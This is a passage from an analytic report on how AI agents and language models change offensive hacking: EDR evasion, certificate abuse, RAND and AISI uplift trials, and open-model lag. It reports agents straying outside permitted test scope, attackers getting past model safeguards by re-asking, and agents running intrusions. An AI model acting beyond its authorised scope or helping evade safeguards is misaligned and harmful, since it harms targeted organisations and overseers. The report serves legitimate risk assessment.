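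Palo Alto Networks sells the product that did the blocking, and a vendor can't count attacks that it missed. The sample also leaves out AI-written malware that nobody recognised as such. McBroom concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how the malware runs, so existing detection still works. That is convincing for the typical program in the sample, but less so for the programs that Avery's model and the criminal laboratory produced, because both efforts aimed to find behaviour that a particular product would miss.

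### Whether evasion destroys itself by spreading

If vendors soon detect any evasion method that many people use, evasion can't remain a commodity for long. The market partly supports this. Sellers offer to keep their tools updated, at least one limits its number of clients, and Sophos' *Shared secret* notes that a newer tool made RansomHub's EDR killer obsolete.

Criminals have found ways to share evasion techniques without all using the same program. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on New Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) Killer Tool* describes a tool for disabling EDR software that multiple ransomware groups used through a shared framework, apparently without copying it from a single leaked source. A language model could take this much further by giving thousands of users a different program each, so a vendor that caught one would not automatically catch the rest.

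This works only if the programs differ in ways that affect EDR detection. Rewriting a program while keeping its central trick defeats signatures, but one good behavioural rule could still catch every version. Most of the variety in the current market is superficial, because attackers leave the core of the published code unchanged. The criminal laboratory collected techniques from public articles, which vendors can also read. There is little public evidence so far that models regularly invent new ways past EDR rather than repackage known ones. Researchers have also found that attacks run by AI are noisy, which gives EDR software more to detect.

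Even if an evasion method soon stops working, it can still be used against the first victims. According to BlackFog, ransomware affiliates often need less than an hour between disabling the EDR product and encrypting the files. A method that lasts three weeks gives them enough time, and the new detection rule protects only the organisations that the gang has not reached yet. Even a failed attempt may not set the attacker back much. Warlock sometimes tries dozens of EDR killers in one intrusion until something works. ESET stresses that detecting a step has value only if defenders respond immediately and decisively. At the British Library, an early alert did not stop the attack.

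### Signs of a lasting commodity

Repeating the same test over time would be the most direct way to find out. Researchers could give an openly available model to people who can't evade EDR themselves, ask them to get past a current business product, share the results with the vendor, and repeat the test every month. If the success rate fell after each update but recovered for a few dollars and without expert help, evasion would have become a lasting commodity. If it recovered only after a specialist had retrained the model or found a new trick, AI would have made experts more productive without replacing them. Neither Avery's figure nor Zhang's test covers a second round of testing.

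The change would probably also be visible in the criminal market. Buyers would stop paying for monthly support once they could renew a method themselves, and the price of getting past business EDR would fall towards that of getting past consumer antivirus. Neither had clearly happened by mid-2026. Incident reports would take longer to show the change, but they would be stronger evidence if crews with no other sign of skill began to succeed repeatedly against organisations that keep their EDR up to date and respond to its alerts, as Beaumont Hospital did in 2021.

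## Abuse of digital certificates

In many company networks, an intruder can use a certificate to log in as a real employee. Endpoint detection is then less likely to notice the intruder, because much of what they do looks like that employee's normal work. Attackers use a different type of certificate to pass off malware as the product of a legitimate software company. Abusing a login certificate mostly takes knowledge, which a language model can supply, but disguising malware this way requires a secret key that somebody has to steal or buy.

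### What a certificate proves

A certificate works with a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret, and the certificate contains the public key and the owner's name. When the owner signs a message or a program with the private key, anyone can check the signature with the public key. The issuer signs the certificate itself.

A valid signature backed by a certificate shows that an issuer the computer trusts linked a public key to a name, and that the signer had the matching private key. The issuer may still have made a mistake, the signer may have stolen the key, or the signed program may be harmful.

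Every certificate has an expiry date, and the issuer can revoke it earlier if something goes wrong. Revocation only helps if other computers check for it and act on it. In Huntress's February case, the driver still worked even though its certificate had been revoked.

### Logging in as someone else

Most large companies manage their staff's accounts with Active Directory, Microsoft's central register of users, computers and permissions. According to industry studies cited by Happe, over 90% of Global Fortune 1000 companies use it. An optional part of it, Active Directory Certificate Services, lets a company issue its own certificates, which employees can use to encrypt files, sign documents or log in.

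*Certified Pre-Owned* (Schroeder and Christensen, 2021) explains how the service issues certificates. An employee's computer creates a pair of keys and sends the server a request. The server compares the request with a template, a set of rules on who may have a certificate, for what purpose and for how long. If the rules allow the request, the server signs a certificate and sends it back.

If those rules are too loose, the company's own server will issue a genuine certificate that lets an ordinary employee, or an intruder using that employee's account, log in as an administrator. The certificate keeps working after the user changes the password, so a reset like the British Library's would not keep out an intruder who had such a certificate.

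Will Schroeder and Lee Christensen worked at SpecterOps, an American company that tests clients' networks by attacking them. They spent several months on the certificate service, which had "largely flown under the radar" of attackers and defenders alike, according to the summary of their talk in InfoconDB's *Certified Pre-Owned* (2021). The rules interact in complicated ways, and five days after publishing, the two had to correct their account of what certain certificates allow.

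Schroeder and Christensen found that nearly every network they had examined for these mistakes was vulnerable. The networks a testing company sees are not a random sample, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a high rate. A more likely reason is that the service is easy to set up badly. They suspected that many administrators had switched on one dangerous setting because it made something work, without fully understanding how it affected security.

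### From a research paper to a free tool

Schroeder and Christensen published the research on 17 June 2021. It described eight ways to gain higher privileges, gave advice on prevention and detection, and came with a free toolkit that companies could use to audit their own settings. The two researchers considered the problems so severe and widespread that they held back their two attack tools for about 45 days, until the Black Hat security conference, where they spoke on 5 August.

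The delay gave defenders time to prepare for attackers who needed a finished tool, but not for experts, who could work from the paper. On 6 July, JUMPSEC's *Securing against new offensive techniques abusing Active Directory Certificate Service* (2021) already described the techniques as a "trivial" way for an attacker inside the network to take administrative control. JUMPSEC is a security firm, and a beginner might not have found them trivial. Still, other professionals had learned in less than three weeks what the original researchers had taken months to work out.

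*Certificates and Pwnage and Patches, Oh My!* (Schroeder and Christensen, 2022) noted that by November 2022 many organisations and testers had realised how common the mistakes were and how easily an attacker could now find and abuse them. That year another researcher, Oliver Lyak, found a flaw in the software itself that also let an attacker gain higher privileges. *Certify 2.0* (SpecterOps, 2025) counts eight new techniques in the four years after the original paper. A further variation, at first thought to be new, had already been described in a blog post.

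The tool also became easier to use. The 2021 version could flag a template as vulnerable without naming the problem, so users had to work it out themselves. The 2025 version names the problem and replaces labels that the average user had found very confusing. Metasploit had made exploits easier to use in much the same way.

Professional testers now use these techniques routinely. TrustFoundry's *Understanding Active Directory Certificate Services* reports that the company's testers still commonly find the mistakes described in 2021, and that the two most frequent ones often provide "a quick win". This is good evidence that the weaknesses persist, but it shows little about how often criminals exploit them. Criminals can download the same tools, and a gang already inside a network has good reason to try them, but it may also have simpler options, such as an administrator's password left in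 a file.

### AI agents in simulated company networks

In July 2021, between SpecterOps's paper and the release of its tools, another group of researchers published a survey of experts on how attackers might use AI. Happe recounts that the group did not expect software to be able to navigate something as complex as an organisation's network on its own any time soon. Researchers were building early versions of such software within three years.

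A system from March 2024 used a language model to run Metasploit after a break-in, though its developers first had to get around the model's safety filters. Early in 2025, Singer and colleagues moved from single machines to networks that an attacker has to cross in several stages. They added software between the model and the attack tools to make the tools simpler to use, and found that even smaller models could then succeed. Much of the difficulty had apparently been in operating the tools, which is also where human beginners get stuck.

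In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito tested agents on a realistic simulation of a company directory. They used an "assumed breach", a common security test in which the attacker starts inside the network. This suits certificate abuse, which requires some initial access. One part of their program planned the attack and kept a branching list of tasks, while another carried out each task and reported back. According to *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a survey of research on AI agents in cyberattacks, they evaluated the program with two OpenAI models.

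The agents took over a first account and moved on to other parts of the network. The researchers did not have to supply reference material on hacking, because the models already contained enough of this knowledge and could often repair their own failed commands. The cost was competitive with that of professional testers, but the results varied from one run to the next.

Such inconsistency is a bigger handicap in a live network than in exploit development, because failed runs can alert the defenders. The experiment also covered the directory as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about certificates. But finding certificate mistakes seems to be a task well suited to a language model. Happe argues that testing company networks largely involves recognising patterns, because so many companies use the same Microsoft software and make the same mistakes setting it up. Testers apply what they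 learned at earlier clients, and even in training exercises, to new ones. The certificate techniques have been public since 2021, with detailed explanations, so a model has had plenty of opportunity to learn them.

Anyone can also now practise on a free simulated directory, deliberately full of weaknesses, which the security company Orange Cyberdefense published in 2023. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (October 2026) used it to benchmark a system that coordinates several models. The paper cites SpecterOps's 2021 research, but that does not establish that the agents abused certificates. The simulated directory spares beginners the work of building a laboratory, but a real company may have fixed the weaknesses it includes.

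Agents have also reached real directories. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes attacks that language models ran through ARTEX, a free tool. The agents listed more than 110,000 entries in company directories and, in at least one case, stole a key that secures logins across a whole network. Endpoint protection blocked some of their attempts to reach the servers that control the directory. The certificate service is one of several routes to the same goal, so an agent that fails on one route can try another.

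This technique now comes close to passing all three tests of a commodity for someone already inside a network with loose certificate rules. The tools are free, they identify the configuration mistake for the user, and they work at other companies that have made the same mistake. Human experts had done most of this work before AI agents could use the tools. A model helps with the remaining judgement, such as deciding which of the many possible mistakes matters in this network and what to do with the certificate afterwards. The attacker still has to get into the network and avoid detection.

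### Malware with a valid signature

Software makers sign their programs so that customers' computers can check who made them and whether anyone has changed them since. An unsigned program from the internet often triggers a warning or does not run. A criminal who signs malware with someone else's certificate can avoid some of these checks, and the victim sees the name of a real company.

This can make even very old malware useful again. *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года* (Antipov, 2026), a July 2026 report on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes how attackers used 75 stolen signatures from DigiCert, which issues certificates to software makers, to get a trojan from 2008 past Windows' protections. The attackers got into one of DigiCert's systems by deceiving someone at the company with a screenshot in a customer support request, so they did not have to break the cryptography.

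Apple normally makes iPhone users install apps through its App Store, where it reviews them first, but developers and companies can obtain certificates for installing apps directly. Grey-market services sell access to these certificates to people who want apps that the store does not offer. Several websites also share leaked or unauthorised certificates, according to Atos' *Rising usage of Apple Developer Certificates for signing Windows malware*. Criminals use such certificates to spread malware on iPhones and to sign Windows programs, which then get past some security controls or simply look more legitimate. The disguise is rather weak, because a control that properly checked the certificate's issuer and purpose should reject an Apple app certificate on a Windows program, but some controls do not check this properly.

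### Stealing certificates with ARTEX

In November 2026 the security company Check Point found that criminals had set AI agents to steal signing certificates. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) explains that the company's researchers could see how attackers used the agents from inside the attackers' own control panels. *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that ten of these installations had exposed their full databases by mistake, including the operators' instructions and the steps the agents took on their own. Operators who leave their databases open are probably not the most competent, so these cases may understate what more careful criminals achieve, but they give a good indication of what people of modest ability can do.

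*36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) describes how one operator used AI agents to attack ten services that sell certificates for signing iPhone apps, from 14 to 29 October. The agents got in through weak passwords and flaws in the services' websites, and took more than 300 certificates along with the passwords that protected them. Only three of the certificates passed a check and could still sign apps.

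The agents processed 36 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) at a cost of about $700 to $1,500, or roughly $230 to $500 for each of the three usable certificates. Certificates that a grey-market service has sold to many customers often expire or are revoked. This had presumably happened to the others, and the usable ones may not have lasted long either.

The campaign succeeded in breaking into websites but was a poor way of getting certificates. It also required hardly any knowledge of certificates. The agents did what they would have done to steal a customer list, and these websites happened to store certificates. The operator mainly had to choose the targets and pay for the model. This is real uplift for someone who could not have broken into ten websites alone, but the skill that AI supplied was ordinary website hacking.

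### Why knowledge spreads further than keys

Knowledge of a certificate mistake remains useful at other companies after an attacker abuses it at one, and a language model can explain the mistake to any number of people. A signing key is much harder to share, because each additional piece of malware signed with it gives defenders another chance to notice. Once the issuer revokes the certificate, all its users lose much of the benefit at the same time. Sellers of EDR killers have a similar problem. A language model also cannot derive a private key from its knowledge of cryptography. It can only help someone steal the key or deceive an issuer into granting a certificate.

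AI could still make signed malware more common by reducing the effort needed to steal signing keys. If agents can search thousands of poorly protected websites and developers' computers, they may find enough keys even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Issuers would then have to revoke certificates faster, and computers would have to check for revocation more reliably than they do now.

Revocation is less effective against abuse of a company's own certificate service. The company can revoke an intruder's certificate, but the intruder can request another until somebody corrects the rules for issuing them. Microsoft can fix a flaw in its software, like the one Lyak found, for all its customers, but it can't as easily correct their settings, because some customers may depend on the unsafe ones. This is why techniques published in 2021 can still work years later, while many methods of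 evading endpoint detection stop working within weeks.

Defenders have an advantage here that they lack in endpoint detection. A corrected setting stays safe until someone changes it back, so a company does not have to keep up with new tricks constantly. The free audit toolkit has existed for as long as the public research, and Happe and Cito expect that language models could recommend improvements or even apply them automatically. A small organisation that cannot afford a certificate specialist might gain more from this help than an intruder does, if it checks its settings before an intruder gets in.

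## RAND's tests of novices and AI agents

Most public evidence on AI and hacking comes from experts who set a model a task and see how far it gets. To measure how much AI helps people hack, researchers also have to compare people who use AI with similar people who don't. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published such a comparison in May 2026 and found little clear benefit from using AI. A month later, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that an AI agent had solved all the challenges used in that comparison with almost no human help.

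### The trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the original study to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial with 157 participants, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Only half of them had access to AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated than those who don't.

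The participants ranged from novices to fairly technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. They were given three attack chains of differing difficulty, each covering an attack from start to finish. The tasks involved operating in a network, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Sperisen and colleagues, participants had eight hours, and those with AI used the leading models of August 2025 as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

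Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them.

A trial of this size could still have missed a real benefit. If novices made up half the participants, with about 39 in each group, and around half of them finished the easiest chain, the gap between the groups would have to reach about 22 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The result on the harder chains is more informative, because a chatbot that made those attacks easy would have produced a difference too large to miss.

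Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish when they would otherwise have given up, it may have saved more time than these figures suggest.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the chatbot seems to have helped people more by giving them some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, than by assisting them throughout the attack. Motivation could also matter outside the laboratory, and the team advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

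Half of the participants with AI had a chatbot refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the benefit of chatbots with their safeguards on. An open-weight model without such safeguards would have refused less often, though in 2025 it might have given worse advice.

### The retest with an agent

For the retest, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, which can write programs and run them on the user's computer. They used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both publicly available models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and together the challenges cost less than $20 to solve. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and had to step in only occasionally, when a process had stopped responding.

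The cost is probably a slight underestimate, because in at least one run a model saved time and money by finding and using the progress a different model had already made on the same target. RAND treats this mainly as a warning about real networks, where an agent could exploit an earlier break-in that the victim had not fully cleaned up.

RAND did not recruit novices for the retest, so the retest measured what the agent could do rather than how much a novice gained from it. The researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, which gave them a reason to keep going when the agent got stuck. A novice would also have to install Claude Code, which RAND concedes some non-technical people may find daunting, and notice when a process had hung. But these are ordinary computer skills, and a chatbot can help with the installation, so RAND's conclusion that people without security expertise could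 now solve these challenges is convincing.

### From advice to action

A chatbot can only advise a person, who has to describe the situation, try the suggestion, read the result and decide what to report back. An agent takes these steps itself. A novice using a chatbot can go wrong at any step, for example by leaving out a crucial detail or failing to recognise that an attempt has worked.

Good advice from a model can also leave a novice without the hardest part, a working attack. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) found that Amazon's model answered security questions better than its predecessor but was no better at solving capture-the-flag challenges. In several cases the model outlined a sound approach but didn't carry it out, at least once because a content filter stopped it.

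A live competition provides better evidence of how much the human user matters. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 players who could consult an AI assistant during a 24-hour university contest. Poor instructions and missing context often held the players back more than the model's reasoning did. Less experienced players tended to write poor prompts, and some kept repeating a question in the hope of a better answer. But a few players with little or no background used the assistant to learn what they needed, and solved challenges that would otherwise have been beyond them.

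The researchers also ran agents on the same challenges. The best one scored 4,900 of 7,700 points for $96.32, enough for second place in the contest. The comparison was not randomised, and the players could choose from a range of models, so some may have used weaker ones than the agents did. Still, the result suggests that a novice can do better by handing the whole task to an agent than by asking a model for help with it.

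The RAND retest changed both the model and how it was used, so its results don't show how much each change contributed, though both probably mattered. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, agents of different designs all performed similarly badly with weaker models, so giving a 2025 chatbot the ability to run commands might not have been enough.

### Other trials of uplift

A chatbot can help novices a great deal with a narrower task. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) tested 24 novices and 24 experts on reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its original source code. Each participant worked on two programs and had AI help with one, chosen at random. With AI, the novices' comprehension rate rose by about 98% and matched the experts' rate. The experts gained little, and the AI's false answers sometimes misled them, particularly about security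 flaws. The researchers mainly recruited people who had already used language models for this work, so the novices were not complete beginners.

This large gain is compatible with RAND's weak result, because someone carrying out a full attack has to get every step right. If an attack has five independent steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If advice raises the chance at each step to 70%, the novice still finishes only about 17% of the time. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time finishes about 77% of its attempts. Real attacks are more complicated, but the arithmetic helps explain how uplift could appear negligible in one test and very large in another less than a year later.

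The best controlled evidence on people working with agents comes from professional security testing. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience in this work. They paired participants mainly by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to attack a simulated company network, knowing only its entry address and which parts they had permission to test. The researchers also ran the agent once on its own. They awarded points for each confirmed security weakness based on its severity.

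| Result | People without AI | People with the agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of confirmed weaknesses | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found weaknesses inside the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Average number of actions outside the permitted area | 0.4 | 25 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent scored higher. The model cost roughly $7.50 per participant, about 5% of what the participants earned. However, a participant without AI got the highest individual score, 158.

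On its own, the agent found many weaknesses in the machines exposed to the internet but got no further. It kept working on one unproductive application. When a participant's agent got stuck on the same application, the participant told it to try another and got into the internal network. Some of this help required little more than persistence. The agent reported to two participants that it had run out of options. One stopped, while the other asked for a broader search, and the agent then got into the internal network. In other cases experience mattered. One participant noticed that an attack was taking longer than it should and asked the agent to investigate. The agent found the problem and eventually took full control of the machine.

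A novice might have been persistent but would probably not have noticed the delay. In each group, 13 of the 20 people had sustained or extensive experience, so the trial shows a large uplift for professionals but provides little evidence about beginners. A single run is also weak evidence of what the agent can do alone. It is still useful to compare with the RAND retest, because the same agent software, with a different model and a larger network to explore, did not finish without human help.

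It is also unclear whether novices benefit more from agents than experts do. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams that used AI agents in a three-day competition with 958 that did not. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. The comparison was not a controlled trial, so differences between the teams may explain part of the result. One plausible explanation is that novices gain most when the agent can do the whole job, and experts when someone still has to direct it.

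### From prepared challenges to real companies

RAND considers it reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". When asked, Claude Code can write and run the kind of attack code that script kiddies used to get from others.

The weakest point in this argument is that nobody was monitoring or defending the targets, so the agent did not need to avoid detection. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people with an agent went outside the permitted area, compared with 2 of the 20 without one. A criminal does not care about permission, but an agent that probes every machine it can find is likely to set off alerts on a monitored network. Sperisen and colleagues accept that future tests need active defenders, and expect that undefended cyber ranges will soon be too easy for models. They add that AI may also be helping defenders,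 which a test of attackers alone cannot measure.

Another objection is that the agent may have seen similar challenges in its training data, since people publish many solutions to capture-the-flag exercises. This could make the retest a poor guide to unusual targets. Familiarity is unlikely to explain all of the agent's success, though, because the agents in the university contest did well on 17 previously unpublished challenges. Familiarity also helps real attackers, because someone looking for unpatched machines is usually exploiting a publicly known flaw, which the model may well have learned about from its training data.

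Safeguards could make more of a difference in a real attack than in RAND's tests. A model has little reason to refuse a prepared challenge, which looks like a legitimate exercise, but a request to attack a named company should be easier to recognise as abuse. RAND's straightforward instructions evidently got past whatever safeguards were active in the retest, but they might not work against a real victim.

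Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that an inexperienced hacker breached 14 companies by giving vague instructions to Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The hacker left "gaping holes" in the work.

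## How fast open models catch up with the strongest ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in 2026 that open-weight models match a new level of hacking ability about four to seven months after a closed model reaches it. People can use a closed model only through its developer, so during those months the developer can control who uses that ability and for what, but nobody can withdraw it once an open-weight model has it.

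### What AISI measures

AISI tests models on narrow tasks and on attacks against whole networks. The narrow tasks are self-contained exercises like those in a capture-the-flag contest, such as exploiting a weakness in a website, taking a program apart or breaking weak cryptography. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on 70 of the narrow tasks, grouped by the experience a person would need to solve them. Of these, 18 suit technical people with little security background, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight require an expert with more than ten.

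The networks are cyber ranges, one of which, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps from the first foothold to the goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers have built in a route to the goal. There are no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model isn't penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

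AISI also tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. It measures length by the time a human expert would take, which may be very different from the time the model takes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a reliability of 80%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, so it should succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks similar to AISI's, and the lengths of those tasks are uncertain because AISI timed experts on just over a third of them and relied on expert guesses for the rest.

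### A doubling time cut by almost half

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. The time horizon would grow to 2.8 times its length in a year at the old rate and almost six times at the new one. Progress from 16-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks would take more than three years at the old rate and just under two at the new one.

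Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. AISI had only six tasks that it expected to take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI had capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable with those of older models. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. AISI does not know whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of an even faster trend.

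The 4.7-month estimate does not depend much on any single model, since leaving any one out gives 4.1 to 5.0 months. Other groups found similar rates. Data from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. Lyptus Research, which tested hacking tasks with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used METR's method and AISI's is similar, so all three estimates could share faults. Still, their similarity makes it unlikely that AISI's faster rate comes only from its choice of tasks.

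### From the first completed range to Zero Energy

Shortly before Mythos Preview came out, no public model could finish a simulated attack on a large company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of such an attack, up from almost nothing 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

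In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six of ten, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also completed a second range, an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5, also tested by AISI, was the second model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. The success rates are very uncertain with so few attempts, but no earlier model had completed either range.

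AISI then spent five months building and securing a much harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate Active Directory systems for corporate, management and research computers. SpecterOps, the firm behind the 2021 research on certificates, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security. The protections include endpoint security software, a dedicated workstation for privileged administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The model starts with a network connection but no login details, and must take administrative control of the research systems.

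AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the designers did not deliberately build in a route to the goal. The two OpenAI models found one themselves by forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI's previous generation of models, failed every time, although it had done better than any other model on The Last Ones. AISI's chief executive,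 Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

### How well defended Zero Energy was

The biggest limitation of the Zero Energy result is that there was no security team, human or AI, to investigate and respond to alerts, only endpoint software that worked automatically. Zero Energy therefore does not test the defence that seems to have saved Beaumont Hospital in 2021.

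Irregular's tests give some reason to think that a response from defenders would have made a difference. In Irregular's separate exercises, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but the two were about equal at evasion, with success rates of 52% and 51%. A model that gets much better at breaking in but not at hiding would presumably do less well against an alert defender.

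AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not apply to the versions most people can use. Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the machines exposed to the outside.

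Other differences from a real company could have made the test easier or harder. Zero Energy was small and lacked the cloud services most companies rely on. It also had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that intruders often exploit. More money, better agent software or a human guide might have improved the models' results, and Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The result is strong evidence that good security settings alone no longer keep the best models out, but much weaker evidence about companies that also have people watching for intruders.

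### How far behind open models are

AISI measures the lag of open models by finding the closed model that each one most closely matches and comparing their release dates. It found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. In July 2026, it estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, based mainly on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months before it. On the ranges, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months before it.

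The longer lag on ranges is more relevant to real intrusions, since an attacker has to link many steps together. But AISI considers it weaker evidence because there are far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. AISI also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Better agent software could help the second problem without any change to the model.

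The headline figure somewhat understates the lag of the other open model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Pro. It was five months behind the strongest closed models on narrow tasks, but more than seven months behind on the range The Last Ones. There it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest closed models for hacking. However, AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

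Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a separate estimate, based on Epoch AI's combined index of hacking benchmarks. GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on that index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Both estimates suggest a delay of around half a year, but they are not precise enough to show whether it is still shrinking.

Open models are also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Claude, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek, which partly makes up for a lower success rate when failed attempts do no harm. The safeguards were little obstacle, as DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task only occasionally and AISI got past this by asking again.

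### Why Kimi K3 scored zero

A few weeks after GLM-5.2 came out, another test seemed to show that open models were much further behind. On 23 July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. On none of the flaws did Kimi K3 achieve code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like in the target program. The best closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 on average.

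Kimi K3 was at least as strong as the models used to estimate the lag at four to seven months. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 also failed to achieve code execution on any of the flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Yet on AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind.

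These results are compatible because a lag in months compares an open model with older closed models, while the joint assessment compared Kimi K3 with the best closed models at the time. The large jump with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had come only that April. An open model level with the closed models of February would be just a few months behind in July, but far less capable than the best closed models.

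The joint assessment also tested the hardest part of a hard task, at which all but one of the public models in Lee and Brumley's tests had failed. Kimi K3's score of zero is therefore what one would expect from a model a few months behind. Scores on AISI's narrow tasks rise more gradually because 62 of the 70 are below expert level, so a model can do well on average without the rare skill of turning a flaw into a working browser attack.

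Kimi K3 could not build a single complete exploit for V8, but it did better at attacking a network with easier weaknesses. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the range in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks without help once someone had given it access. For an attacker targeting poorly protected organisations, that ability is probably more useful than being able to build V8 exploits.

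Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the closed models were tested with their safeguards off, so they were not the versions ordinary customers get. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, unlike the default filters that Wang and colleagues tested on GPT-5.5. A criminal without special access may therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

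### The gap in December

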